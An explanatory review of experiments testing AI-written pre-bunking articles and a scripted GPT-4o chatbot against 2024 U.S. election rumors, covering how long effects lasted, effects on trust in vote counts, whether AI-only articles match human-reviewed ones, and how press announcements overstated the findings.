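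A week later, the voters who returned answered the same questions about rumors and elections, without reading another article. Uneven dropout can bias a comparison between groups, but 82.5% of the pre-bunked group and 81.5% of the control group came back, a difference well within chance. Voters over 65 returned more often than those under 30, so YouGov reweighted the second sample to match the first.

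### Why the gap closed

In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, the revised version of their preprint, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) estimate that the treatment effect shrank from −0.551 points immediately after treatment to −0.167 a week later (standard error 0.071). The 95% confidence interval for the later estimate runs from about −0.31 to −0.03, so some effect probably lasted, but it could be close to zero.

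| | Before reading | Minutes after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rumor confidence, control group | 4.89 | 5.32 | 4.87 |
| Average rumor confidence, pre-bunked group | 4.85 | 4.78 | 4.70 |
| Share leaning toward the rumor, control group | 44.2% | 48.8% | 43.4% |
| Share leaning toward the rumor, pre-bunked group | 44.6% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

The pre-bunked voters' average belief in the rumor fell slightly further over the week. The gap between the groups closed because the control group's average came back down, although nobody in the study had corrected the rumor for them. Control group members who returned for the follow-up averaged 4.87, almost the same as their starting average of 4.82.

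Most of the harm that the pre-bunking articles prevented would therefore have faded without them within a couple of weeks. Perhaps the Breitbart articles never changed many minds, and voters gave more weight to something they had just read. A brief rise in belief can still matter if people act on it before it fades, for instance by sharing the story or staying home on Election Day, but the researchers did not measure either.

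Republicans kept little of the correction. In the pre-bunked group, the share of Republicans leaning toward believing the rumor fell from 75.7% to 73.5% after the reading. A week later it was 74.5%, compared with 75.6% in the control group.

The effect of the voter-rolls article seems to have lasted best. The share of people leaning toward that rumor fell from 44.2% at the start to 39.6% at follow-up in the pre-bunked group, and rose from 42.1% to 43.7% in the control group. This may be because the explanation about placeholder birth dates is easy to remember. But each of these groups had only around 350 people left, and for the blue-shift rumor the same comparison favored the control group by 3.5 points.

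### If the rumor comes back

Real rumors often return. If voters heard the voter-rolls story every few days, their belief might never fade, and a pre-bunking article could be more useful than the follow-up suggests. Repetition could also weaken the effect of pre-bunking, since people tend to believe claims more when they are familiar. More than four in ten voters leaned toward these mostly four-year-old rumors, and a single article whose effect fades in two weeks is unlikely to have sustained that belief.

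It isn't clear how many people hear such rumors constantly. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined surveys with data on people's online activity around the 2020 and 2022 elections. Most Trump supporters came across little content of any kind about election fraud. Only a minority may therefore see such rumors repeatedly online, though online data would miss a rumor heard at a rally or from a neighbor.

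The follow-up also can't show whether the pre-bunked voters would have resisted the rumor a second time, because it measured what remained of the effects of one day's reading. To find out how long protection lasts, researchers have to wait after the pre-bunking message before showing people the misinformation.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 participants in total. Van der Linden is again a co-author. In the first experiment, people read a message defending the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming. Then, either immediately or after a median of 8 or 29 days, they saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree. The message's effect on people's estimates of scientific agreement was 0.74 standard deviations immediately,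 0.38 after 8 days and 0.28 after 29 days.

Roughly half of the protection survived the first week. That is encouraging for pre-bunking by text, although a message about how much scientists agree is probably easier to remember than several facts about voting machines. The protection declined fastest at the start, which counts against McGuire's suggestion that it might need a few days to develop.

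### Booster messages

A "booster" is a later message meant to restore fading protection. In the climate experiment, one group reread the original message after about 8 days. At 29 days, the effect was 0.48 standard deviations in this group and 0.28 in people who had read the message once. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

The evidence from videos is clearer. Maertens and colleagues showed people a short video about emotional manipulation, which improved their ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones by about 0.30 standard deviations. They then compared several boosters, shown about nine days after the first video. The effects after 29 days were:

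| Booster | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.23 |
| The original video again | 0.25 |
| A video warning about the threat of misinformation | 0.26 |
| A video repeating how to spot the manipulation | 0.44 |

Boosters don't always work. An online game in which players spread fake news had a large effect at first (0.78 standard deviations), but the effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. A second game did not produce a significant effect at 29 days either.

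Across the experiments, the best predictor of lasting protection was how much people remembered of the original message. The video that only warned about the threat did not significantly improve memory or motivation to resist. If this also holds for elections, an office reminding voters about the voter-rolls rumor should repeat the explanation about placeholder birth dates, since another general warning that misinformation exists would probably add little.

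Linegar and colleagues suggest that their articles might need regular boosting, but they did not test a booster in the 2024 article experiment. A booster would have made little difference there because belief faded in the control group anyway, and boosters are most useful when a rumor is about to return.

### Trust in the vote count

Trust in elections did not rise after the reading. The researchers asked voters how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that officials would accurately count their own ballot, the ballots in their county, and ballots across the country. Confidence fell on all three questions in both groups, and pre-bunking clearly reduced the fall on only one of them:

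| Ballots | Control group | Pre-bunked group | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own ballot | 7.81 → 7.29 (−0.52) | 7.93 → 7.44 (−0.49) | +0.03 |
| County | 7.76 → 7.35 (−0.41) | 7.83 → 7.48 (−0.35) | +0.06 |
| National | 6.62 → 6.25 (−0.37) | 6.69 → 6.52 (−0.17) | +0.20 |

For the national count, the researchers' main estimate of the treatment effect is 0.189, with a standard error of 0.046. The pre-bunking articles prevented about half of the damage that the Breitbart articles did. For the county count, the estimate is 0.089, with a standard error of 0.047, which is just short of statistical significance.

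People's confidence in their own ballots fell the most, perhaps because it started high and had further to fall, and the pre-bunking articles made almost no difference to it. This disappointing result matters because the registered hypothesis, as the preprint words it, was that pre-bunked voters would be more confident that "their votes" would be accurately counted. The researchers focused on the national question, arguing that confidence is lower there and that national fraud is more on voters' minds. Those reasons are sensible, but they also put the focus on the only question with a clear effect.

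A week later, no detectable effect remained on any of the three questions. For the national count, the estimated effect was 0.015 (standard error 0.054), with a confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.12. A lasting effect as large as the immediate one is therefore very unlikely.

Again, the gap closed mainly because the control group recovered. The share of control voters who were more confident than not in the national count fell from 68.4% to 63.9% after the reading, then rose to 69.3% at follow-up. In the pre-bunked group, it fell from 69.0% to 66.2%, then rose to 69.5%. The pre-bunking articles had reduced a loss of trust that was temporary in both groups.

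### What the announcements claimed

In the preprint, the researchers report a lasting effect only on belief in the rumors, and they acknowledge that the result for election confidence went against their registered prediction. Caltech gives a different impression in its announcement. It says the AI-written articles mitigated a fall in election confidence, and continues, "This effect was still measurable a week later and held across party lines." Most readers would conclude that the benefit to election confidence lasted.

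The confusion may have started with the researchers. They wrote in the preprint's significance statement, a short summary for general readers, that the articles reduced belief in misinformation and increased electoral confidence, "with effects persisting one week." A press officer working from that sentence could easily have written what Caltech published.

The word "increasing" is misleading too. Pre-bunked voters ended the first survey more confident than the control group, which is what researchers usually mean by an increase, but less confident than before they started reading. The experiment therefore gives election officials no evidence that sending out these articles would raise trust above its current level.

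In the published abstract, which WashU reproduces, the researchers claim a lasting effect only on belief in the rumors and describe the effect on election confidence as offsetting a decline.

### Why correcting one rumor may not restore trust

Other researchers have had the same difficulty. In *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections*, Carey, Chun and colleagues (2024) studied the 2022 election for governor of Arizona, which the Republican Kari Lake narrowly lost to the Democrat Katie Hobbs. Lake and her allies falsely claimed that ballot-printing errors in Maricopa County were part of a plot to suppress conservative votes. In December 2022, 2,896 Americans read either a fact-check of this claim or an article about birdwatching.

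The fact-check reduced belief that the problems had occurred only in conservative areas by 0.27 points on a four-point scale, but reduced belief that Hobbs was not the rightful winner by only 0.06 points. Confidence in the 2022 vote count did not improve. The estimated effect was −0.025 points, also on a four-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.056 to 0.008, so any benefit was probably very small.

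In late January 2023, at least a month after the fact-check, 2,002 of the participants answered again. The effect on the claim about conservative areas had shrunk to 0.11 points but was still measurable. Confidence in the 2022 election was still no higher than in the control group.

The participants in Arizona's case had not read an article promoting the rumor right beforehand, so there was no recent loss of trust to reverse. This probably explains why Carey and colleagues found no effect on general confidence even immediately, while Linegar and colleagues found a brief one. Both results fit the view that refuting a rumor can briefly stop it from lowering trust but doesn't build trust.

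A voter might accept a correction and still distrust elections, partly because a single case is weak evidence about a whole country. A voter who learns that New Jersey's strange birth dates have an innocent explanation learns little about voting machines in Georgia, and someone who suspects fraud usually has more than one reason.

Carey and colleagues point out that survey answers often reflect whatever comes to mind first, and a question about elections in general may not remind people of a particular fact-check. Or a voter may notice that the fact-check conflicts with their belief in fraud, and decide that the fraud must have happened by some other method.

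Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024), a review of the evidence, similarly concludes that corrections work best against the specific claim they address and are less effective against broad claims about elections or at raising general trust.

General distrust can change, however. Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, gave conservative Republicans much more information in the four days before the 2024 election. Participants worked through about 24 modules on topics such as noncitizen voting and how officials track ballots, with an AI tutor to explain the material. The modules corrected false claims from both parties. A control group studied the three branches of government in the same format.

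Among the 871 participants, general confidence in elections, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, ended up 9.6 points higher than in the control group. Among those who were distrustful at the start, the difference was 14.7 points. The short AI-written articles made a difference of about 1.9 points on the same scale, and only by limiting a fall in confidence. The effect of the modules was still present two weeks later, after Donald Trump had won. A victory usually makes the winner's supporters more confident in the count, but it would have done so in both groups.

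Stagnaro and colleagues offered participants an incentive to learn the facts, but not to change their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a quiz about the election material also gained more confidence, which suggests that learning many facts helped, although better learners may differ in other ways. Because the material covered 24 topics, it could address many of a skeptic's reasons at once, unlike a short article about one rumor. But few voters would finish such a course without an incentive.

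## Can the AI work without human review?

AI-written articles are attractive mainly for their speed, and election offices would lose much of it if experts had to work on every article as they did on the first. Linegar and colleagues therefore compared the one article that experts had reviewed with the AI-only articles, which the model wrote from the final prompt with no human feedback on the text about each new rumor, and found no significant difference. The AI-only articles clearly worked, but the experiment can't show whether human feedback would have improved them.

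### One reviewed article and four AI-only articles

The human-reviewed article was about voter fraud, and the AI-only articles covered the other four rumors. The researchers compared the treatment effect for voter fraud with the effect for the other rumors combined. According to Linegar and colleagues' slides, 834 voters were in the voter-fraud groups and 3,459 in the rest.

AI wrote all five articles. Even the AI-only articles benefited from expert work, because they came from the prompt that the reviewers had refined on voter fraud. The comparison therefore tests whether a prompt refined on one rumor works as well on others, which is a narrower question than whether AI can replace expert writers. The researchers acknowledge in the preprint that their design can't directly compare human-written with AI-written articles.

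Even the narrower question is hard to answer from these data, because review wasn't the only difference between the human-reviewed article and the others. The reviewed article also dealt with a different rumor, about which voters held different beliefs to begin with, and they read a different Breitbart article after it. Random assignment made the groups of voters similar, but any difference in results could still come from the rumor or the Breitbart article rather than the review.

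The rumors did differ. Among control voters with the same starting belief and similar backgrounds, those assigned to one of the four AI-only rumors ended up 0.24 points more confident in their rumor than those assigned to voter fraud (standard error 0.10). The difference came largely from the report on New Jersey's voter rolls, which raised belief by a full point. Because the pre-bunking articles worked mostly by preventing such increases, the larger increases for the AI-only rumors probably made the AI-only articles look better in the comparison.

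The study had only one human-reviewed article, so even with more participants, the researchers couldn't have separated the effect of human review from the peculiarities of that article.

### What the numbers show

The human-reviewed article changed rumor confidence by −0.477 points right after the reading. The estimated difference between the AI-only articles and the human-reviewed one was −0.096, with a standard error of 0.146. The AI-only effect was therefore:

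−0.477 − 0.096 = −0.573

A negative difference means that the AI-only articles lowered belief more, and a positive one means that they did worse. The 95% confidence interval is:

−0.096 ± 1.96 × 0.146 = about −0.38 to +0.19

The data are reasonably compatible with both ends of this range, from the AI-only articles being much better than the human-reviewed article to their being 0.19 points worse. A 0.19-point shortfall would be a loss of about 40% of the human-reviewed article's effect.

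At follow-up, the difference was 0.123 in favor of the human-reviewed article, with a standard error of 0.166 and an interval from about −0.20 to +0.45. The average effect of all five articles had shrunk to −0.167 by then. Given the group sizes, these figures imply a lasting effect of about −0.27 for the human-reviewed article and −0.14 for the AI-only ones. But the interval includes differences more than twice as large as the average effect, so the follow-up provides almost no evidence about which kind of article had the more lasting effect.

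The researchers made the same comparison for confidence in the national vote count, where a larger positive effect is better:

| Outcome | Human-reviewed article | AI-only articles | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Estimate favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor confidence, minutes after | −0.477 | −0.573 | −0.096 (−0.38 to +0.19) | AI-only |
| Rumor confidence, follow-up | about −0.27 | about −0.14 | +0.123 (−0.20 to +0.45) | Human-reviewed |
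| Election confidence, minutes after | +0.311 | +0.161 | −0.150 (−0.37 to +0.07) | Human-reviewed |
| Election confidence, follow-up | +0.103 | −0.005 | −0.108 (−0.37 to +0.15) | Human-reviewed |

Three of the four estimates favor the human-reviewed article. This is weak evidence, because the same voters answered all the questions and every interval includes zero, but it doesn't suggest that human feedback is useless.

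The human-reviewed article on voter fraud prevented nearly all of the immediate loss of confidence in the national vote count, while the AI-only articles on the other four rumors prevented less than half. For voter fraud, average confidence fell from 6.41 to 6.02 in the control group and from 6.64 to 6.63 in the pre-bunked group. For the other four rumors, it fell from 6.67 to 6.31 in the control group and from 6.70 to 6.50 in the pre-bunked group.

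That article may have been more reassuring because of the experts' work, or because refuting claims of widespread voter fraud does more for trust in the national count than explaining birth dates in New Jersey. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

When a difference is not statistically significant, it may be tiny, or the study may have been too imprecise to detect a large one. A study with ten participants would probably find no significant difference between an excellent article and a useless one.

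This comparison was too imprecise to reliably detect anything but a very large loss of effectiveness. If the AI-only articles were truly half as effective as the human-reviewed one, a loss of about 0.24 points, the researchers would have found a significant difference only about 37% of the time, given the standard error of 0.146. For an 80% chance of finding one, the true loss would have had to be about 0.41 points, or about 86% of the human-reviewed article's effect.

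Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that two things are about equally good. They decide how large a difference would matter in practice, called the equivalence margin, then collect enough data to see whether the whole confidence interval fits inside that margin. If the margin were 0.1 points either way, an interval from −0.05 to +0.07 would show equivalence, but one from −0.38 to +0.19 would not.

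If an election office only cares whether AI-only articles are much worse, only the +0.19 end of the interval matters. The AI-only articles would narrowly pass if the office accepted articles up to 0.2 points worse, but would fail if it accepted only 0.1. At follow-up, they would fail under either limit.

Researchers need to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that gives the answer they want. Linegar and colleagues did not set one, and they state that they did not pre-register the comparison. The comparison is reasonable to make in data collected for another purpose, but it shouldn't carry much weight in a decision to stop reviewing articles.

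The evidence that the AI-only articles worked is much stronger. The AI-only effect is −0.573. Combining the published standard errors gives a standard error of about 0.08 for this effect, so its confidence interval runs from roughly −0.7 to −0.4. The researchers compared voters who had read about the same rumor, so differences between rumors don't affect this estimate. A prompt refined on voter fraud therefore produced useful articles about other rumors without further feedback, at least on average.

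The AI-only articles varied a lot around that average. The one on voter rolls prevented almost all of a one-point rise in belief, while the one on the blue shift made no visible difference. Some of this variation is chance, and some probably comes from the rumor articles. But an official publishes one particular article, which may be ineffective even if the average is good. Review might be most valuable for catching ineffective articles, but the experiment did not test whether reviewers can recognize them.

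### How the claim changed

The researchers and their universities have described the result in several ways, some more accurate than others. In the discussion section of the 2025 preprint, Linegar and colleagues correctly write that they find "no evidence" that human feedback made the articles more effective. But the preprint also contains the phrase "as effective as", which claims that articles with and without human feedback were equally effective.

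In the published abstract, which WashU reproduces, the researchers write that articles with human feedback were "no more effective" than AI-only articles. This wording is more cautious, but many readers will still take it to mean that feedback brought no benefit. The plural "articles" also suggests a broader test, but the preprint describes only one article written with human feedback. From this, the researchers conclude that "per-rumour human effort can be substantially reduced once the prompt is in place".

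Caltech goes further in its announcement, quoting Linegar as saying that purely AI-written articles were "just as effective" and stating that the system can produce articles for new rumors "without the need for further human review." The AI-only articles did well without several rounds of revision, so it is sensible to reduce the work on each rumor. But the experiment doesn't justify dropping review altogether, because the researchers measured only what voters believed. An article with a factual error might be just as persuasive, so accuracy is a separate reason for someone to read each article before publication.

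Savat reports that AI-generated articles were "no less effective" once experts had refined the instructions, and that human experts "remain essential for developing and refining interventions". Both can be true if the experts' job is to refine the prompt. Neither statement makes clear whether someone should check each new article.

The least accurate description of the first study comes from the researchers' own later paper. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar and colleagues write that the first study found no evidence that AI-written articles were less effective "than human ones", but that study included no human-written articles. They do acknowledge that the design of their later experiment, in which AI wrote all the materials, does not isolate the effect of AI authorship.

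### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would compare three versions of an article about each rumor: one written by experts without AI, one written by the model from the final prompt, and a copy of the model's version revised by experts. All three would use the same facts and be about the same length. Voters would be randomly assigned to read one of the versions or an unrelated article, and would then read the same rumor article. Any difference in the versions' effects would then come from how people or the AI had written them.

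The experiment would need many rumors, so that one unusually good or bad article doesn't decide the result. Some should be new, since experts and AI models have had years to learn the standard replies to old ones. The researchers should also record how long each version took. An office could accept an hour of review even for a small benefit, but if review takes three days, an unreviewed article might do more good by reaching voters before the rumor does.

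A sensible equivalence margin might be 0.15 points, a little under a third of the half-point effect in the 2024 experiment. If voters' answers varied as much as they did then, about 3,400 people per version would give a confidence interval of roughly ±0.1 points, narrow enough to show equivalence if the versions had nearly identical effects. Testing three versions would require about 10,000 voters, plus a control group, compared with 4,293 in the 2024 experiment.

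Testing whether the versions' effects last equally well would take about nine times as many people. The margin would be a third of the follow-up effect, or only about 0.05 points, and the required sample grows with the square of the precision.

The researchers would also have to decide what to tell readers about who wrote the article. People might react to the words "written by AI" regardless of the text, so a fair test of the writing would leave out the byline or assign it at random.

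The evidence on such labels is mixed. In the second experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, some participants read a misleading article with a human byline and others read one with an AI byline. The article influenced both groups' reasoning about equally. That suggests readers don't automatically discount AI-written text, but the article was written to mislead them rather than to correct a rumor, and its byline gave them no reason to suspect political bias.

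In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. ChatGPT was less persuasive when participants had first read that its training data favored sources aligned with the opposing party. Voters who distrust election officials may well suspect an election office's AI of the same bias. An office that plans to label its articles as AI-written should therefore test them with the label on.

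## Does a chatbot do better than an article?

In their second experiment, Linegar and colleagues gave some voters a pre-bunking article and others a conversation with a chatbot that used the same material. They predicted in their pre-registration that the chatbot would have the stronger effect. The article's estimated effect on rumor confidence was more than twice as large as the chatbot's, while the chatbot seemed to do better on election confidence. However, the experiment was too imprecise to establish either difference.

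The researchers describe the experiment in a working paper dated July 14, 2026. YouGov surveyed 5,432 registered voters between October 24 and November 4, 2024, at the end of the presidential campaign. Of these, 4,385 (81%) answered again between November 11 and 15, after Donald Trump had won.

A computer assigned each voter to one of two topics, voter rolls or voting by noncitizens, each with two rumors. The voter-rolls rumors were about dead "ghost voters" in New Mexico and registered voters supposedly over 150 years old. The pre-bunked group read or discussed refutations of both rumors on their topic. The control group read or discussed AI-written material about making a plan to vote and about voting rights for people with felony convictions. Everyone then read two short rumor articles on their assigned topic and answered questions about rumors and elections.

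### A chatbot that follows a script

The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, but it was much more restricted than ChatGPT. It had three components:

- One read the voter's message and classified it, for instance as an answer, a follow-up question, a disagreement or a change of subject. It also looked for frustration and for attempts to trick the chatbot into harmful or false replies.
- One kept track of the script and decided whether to ask a follow-up question, repeat the last question or move on.
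- One wrote the reply, using the text of the pre-bunking articles, facts from CISA and the conversation so far.

A voter might respond to the chatbot's point about ghost voters by asking how officials learn that someone has died. The first component would classify this as a follow-up question, the second would keep the script at the current step, and the third would answer from the article and the CISA facts before returning to the script.

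The script began by offering "a refresher about claims of election fraud". The chatbot then presented the arguments against each rumor in turn, asking for the voter's reaction, and finally asked whether the voter now thought differently about the claims. It could also draw on GPT-4o's general knowledge, so the two formats did not contain exactly the same information. But the script kept them close enough that a large difference in results would probably come from the format.

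### Results for both formats together

The researchers' main analysis combines the two formats. It mostly measures the chatbot, because they assigned 4,808 voters to it and only 624 to the article. These are the treatment effects, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Outcome | Minutes after | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rumor confidence | −0.320 (0.054) | −0.200 (0.079) |
| National election confidence | +0.163 (0.039) | +0.077 (0.070) |

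The effect on rumor confidence was still present at follow-up one to three weeks later, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.35 to −0.05. More than 60% of the immediate effect remained, compared with 30% in the August experiment, mainly because the immediate effect was smaller this time. The lasting effects in the two experiments, −0.200 and −0.167, were almost the same.

Right after the reading or conversation, the effect on rumor confidence was about −0.3 among Democrats, independents and Republicans alike. At follow-up, it was statistically significant only among independents, though the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance.

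The immediate effect on election confidence was also similar to the August result, and it again appeared only for the national count. Pre-bunking did not significantly change voters' confidence that officials would accurately count their own ballots or those in their county. By the follow-up survey, the effect on confidence in the national count was no longer statistically significant.

### The winner effect

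Linegar and colleagues suggest that the election hid a lasting gain in election confidence. Supporters of the winning side usually become more confident in the vote count, which political scientists call the winner effect. Before the election, Republicans were 0.18 points less confident in the national count than Democrats with similar backgrounds and the same starting confidence. After Trump's victory, they were 0.82 points more confident. This one-point swing is about six times the immediate effect of pre-bunking.

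The winner effect can't have biased the comparison, because the two groups had about equal shares of Republicans. But it could have made a lasting benefit harder to detect. A Republican whose confidence jumped to 10 after the victory would give the same answer with or without pre-bunking, hiding any benefit. The election also moved people's answers in many directions, which made the estimate less precise. Its standard error nearly doubled between the two surveys, from 0.039 to 0.070, while in August it rose only from 0.046 to 0.054. If the full effect of 0.163 had lasted, the researchers would have found it statistically significant only about 64% of the time.

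The results by party fit this explanation, but only loosely. If Trump's victory pushed many Republicans to the top of the scale, the effect of pre-bunking should have shrunk mainly among them. The estimate for Republicans fell from 0.245 to 0.056, while the estimate for Democrats fell only from 0.111 to 0.094. But the standard error for Democrats at follow-up was 0.123, so the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

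A simpler explanation is that the benefit faded. In the August experiment, the effect on election confidence fell from 0.189 to 0.015 with no election in between. The modules that Stagnaro and colleagues tested still had a clear effect after the same election, so a larger effect can last through a change of winner. The winner effect makes the follow-up result uncertain, but it isn't evidence that there was a lasting gain.

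### Did the protection spread to other rumors?

The researchers also asked voters about the topic they had not been assigned. Voters who had discussed voter rolls, for example, rated a rumor about noncitizens. Pre-bunking lowered belief in these other rumors by 0.480 points immediately (standard error 0.088) and by 0.436 points at follow-up (standard error 0.139). Linegar and colleagues conclude that pre-bunking builds broader resistance to election misinformation.

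However, the effect was 50% larger on the other rumors than on the one being refuted, which is odd because a refutation should work best against its own target.

The most likely reason is that the two numbers are on different scales. The researchers describe both measures as running from 0 to 10, but their published figures for the other rumors don't fit that range. In the control group, their simplest model predicts voters' later belief from their earlier belief, x, and the average belief rose by about 0.17:

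1.21 + 0.893x = x + 0.17

x = 1.04 ÷ 0.107 = about 9.7

An average of 9.7 out of 10 would mean that almost every voter was certain the rumors were true. The same calculation for the assigned rumors gives 4.7, which matches the reported average. The researchers probably added up voters' answers about two other rumors, making a scale from 0 to 20. In that case, the effect per rumor was −0.24 immediately and −0.22 at follow-up.

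On that reading, the spillover was about three-quarters as large as the direct effect at first and about equal to it later. That is still a large spillover, and it has several possible explanations.

The two topics overlap. A voter who learns how officials maintain the rolls has also learned something about whether noncitizens could stay on them unnoticed. CISA's facts about election safeguards apply to both topics. The experiment can't show how much this overlap matters, because both of its topics were about ineligible voters. A better test would include a less closely related rumor, such as hacked voting machines.

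The estimated spillover to other rumors was larger for the article than for the chatbot (−0.747 and −0.461 on the researchers' scale), though the difference was well within what chance could produce. Spillover may have occurred because the chatbot conversations moved on to other rumors, but the article's result is some evidence against this, since its text was fixed.

Voters may also have become warier of election claims in general, or guessed which answers the researchers wanted. Guessing is a less convincing explanation because the effect hardly shrank over the following weeks. General wariness is harder to rule out, and it would do harm as well as good if it made voters doubt true reports of problems. The researchers could test this by checking whether pre-bunked voters believed true claims less, but they report no such result for this experiment.

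### The article and the chatbot compared

In the appendix, Linegar and colleagues estimate the effect of each format separately:

| Outcome | Article | Chatbot | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Estimate favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor confidence, minutes after | −0.659 | −0.290 | 0.369 (0.00 to 0.74) | Article |
| Rumor confidence, follow-up | −0.477 | −0.163 | 0.314 (−0.25 to 0.87) | Article |
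| National election confidence, minutes after | +0.021 | +0.203 | 0.182 (−0.05 to 0.41) | Chatbot |
| National election confidence, follow-up | −0.096 | +0.082 | 0.178 (−0.27 to 0.63) | Chatbot |

The article's advantage over the chatbot on rumor confidence is just short of statistically significant. It also depends somewhat on the analysis. When the researchers used a slightly different model and included voters who had answered the main questions but never finished the survey, the estimates were −0.498 for the article and −0.271 for the chatbot.

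The intervals are wide because so few people read the article. With a standard error of 0.189, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 0.53 points, about as large as the articles' whole effect in August. Assigning half the voters to each format would have lowered the minimum detectable difference to about 0.34 points without surveying more people. The researchers put 90% of voters in the chatbot condition because they mainly wanted a precise estimate of the chatbot's effect and already had evidence that articles work.

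In the August experiment, the articles lowered rumor confidence by 0.551, which is close to the second experiment's estimate for the article and nearly twice the chatbot's effect. They also affected national election confidence about as much as the chatbot did. The article's estimate of 0.021 in the second experiment may therefore be unusually low by chance, and the chatbot's apparent advantage on trust may not be real. Comparing experiments with different rumors, AI models and dates is risky, but the August results give no reason to prefer the chatbot.

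*On (Mis)Information*, Linegar's 2026 doctoral dissertation, is more positive, stating that the chatbot conversations raise confidence in the audiences "whose trust is most fragile". The estimated gain was largest among Republicans, who trusted the count least before the election. But the difference between Republicans' and Democrats' gains was not statistically significant, and little of the Republicans' gain remained at follow-up.

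One problem with the chatbot was getting people to talk to it. Voters had to leave the survey for a separate website, and 1,480 of the 4,808 (31%) sent fewer than three messages. If the chatbot had no effect on those people, its effect on everyone else would have been about −0.42 (−0.290 ÷ 0.69), still smaller than the article's estimate. An election office would probably have more trouble getting people to use a chatbot than the researchers did, because YouGov's panelists had already agreed to take a survey.

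### Open-ended conversations about conspiracy theories

A lot of the interest in using chatbots to correct false beliefs comes from a much more successful experiment. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% and was still lower two months later. Belief in unrelated conspiracy theories also fell, much as belief in other rumors did in the election experiment.

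The method differs from Linegar and colleagues' chatbot in that it is debunking. Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why, and the AI then argued against those reasons. Participants did not receive a persuasive article in the theory's favor afterwards.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment with new participants and newer models. In one of the paper's two studies, 336 people discussed their conspiracy theory with GPT-5.2, and their average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a scale from 0 to 100. It fell by 1.4 points in a control group that chatted about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Of those who had leaned toward believing their theory, 23% leaned against it afterwards, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

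On the same 100-point scale, the election chatbot lowered belief by only about 3 points. The effect was small partly because many voters did not believe the rumors and had little room to change. That can't be the main reason, because Republicans' belief averaged about 7 out of 10 before the experiment, and the effect on them was also only about 3 points out of 100.

Linegar and colleagues attribute their smaller effects partly to the factual limits they set on the chatbot and partly to the heated final days of the campaign. The script probably matters too, because a voter who distrusts the rolls over something that happened in their own town would still hear about New Mexico.

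### Is it the conversation or the facts?

If conversation is what makes these chatbots effective, an article is a poor substitute. *Just the Facts* tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time, in a study of 1,290 believers using GPT-4:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
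| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tried to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| AI tried to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Removing the facts and arguments was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. In that version, the AI still disagreed with participants but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. The study could not reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may matter a little. Still, the result supports the suspicion that the refutation in a pre-bunking article does more than the imitation of fake news before it.

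Costello and colleagues then replaced the conversation with a single AI-written message answering the participant's reasons. The message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (uncertainty range 58% to 101%). So the back-and-forth may help, but most of the effect doesn't depend on it.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with British adults about political issues were 41% more persuasive than a static message with GPT-4o, and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The static messages therefore had 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect, which is not far from 79%. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found that both live exchanges and static messages shifted people's opinions, and it questions whether conversation is inherently more persuasive.

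Conversation has shown even less of an advantage in health research. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial with 915 Americans who had never been screened. A chatbot and a single AI-written message each raised their intention to take a stool test by about 13 points out of 100, with no significant difference between them, although the chatbot took three minutes longer.

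*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,297 parents talked to a chatbot, read ordinary government leaflets, or did neither. The leaflets raised parents' intention to vaccinate their child by 0.53 standard deviations, and the two versions of the chatbot raised it by 0.48 and 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had an effect. As in the election experiment, some people would not talk to the chatbot. More than 30 parents in each chatbot group began the session but never gave a final answer, compared with nine in the leaflet group.

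Believing that the source is an impartial machine doesn't seem essential either. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked when people thought they were talking to a human expert. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite being recognized as AI. In data that Costello and colleagues pooled from three experiments, people who trusted AI more did change their beliefs more, but even those with fairly low trust moved by about 11 points.

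AI probably adds the ability to find the right facts quickly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) traced AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the larger amount of information it could produce. After coaching, the humans could match an AI that had to reply at human speed and length. Linegar and colleagues' chatbot could make little use of this ability because its script and source material limited it to roughly what was in the article.

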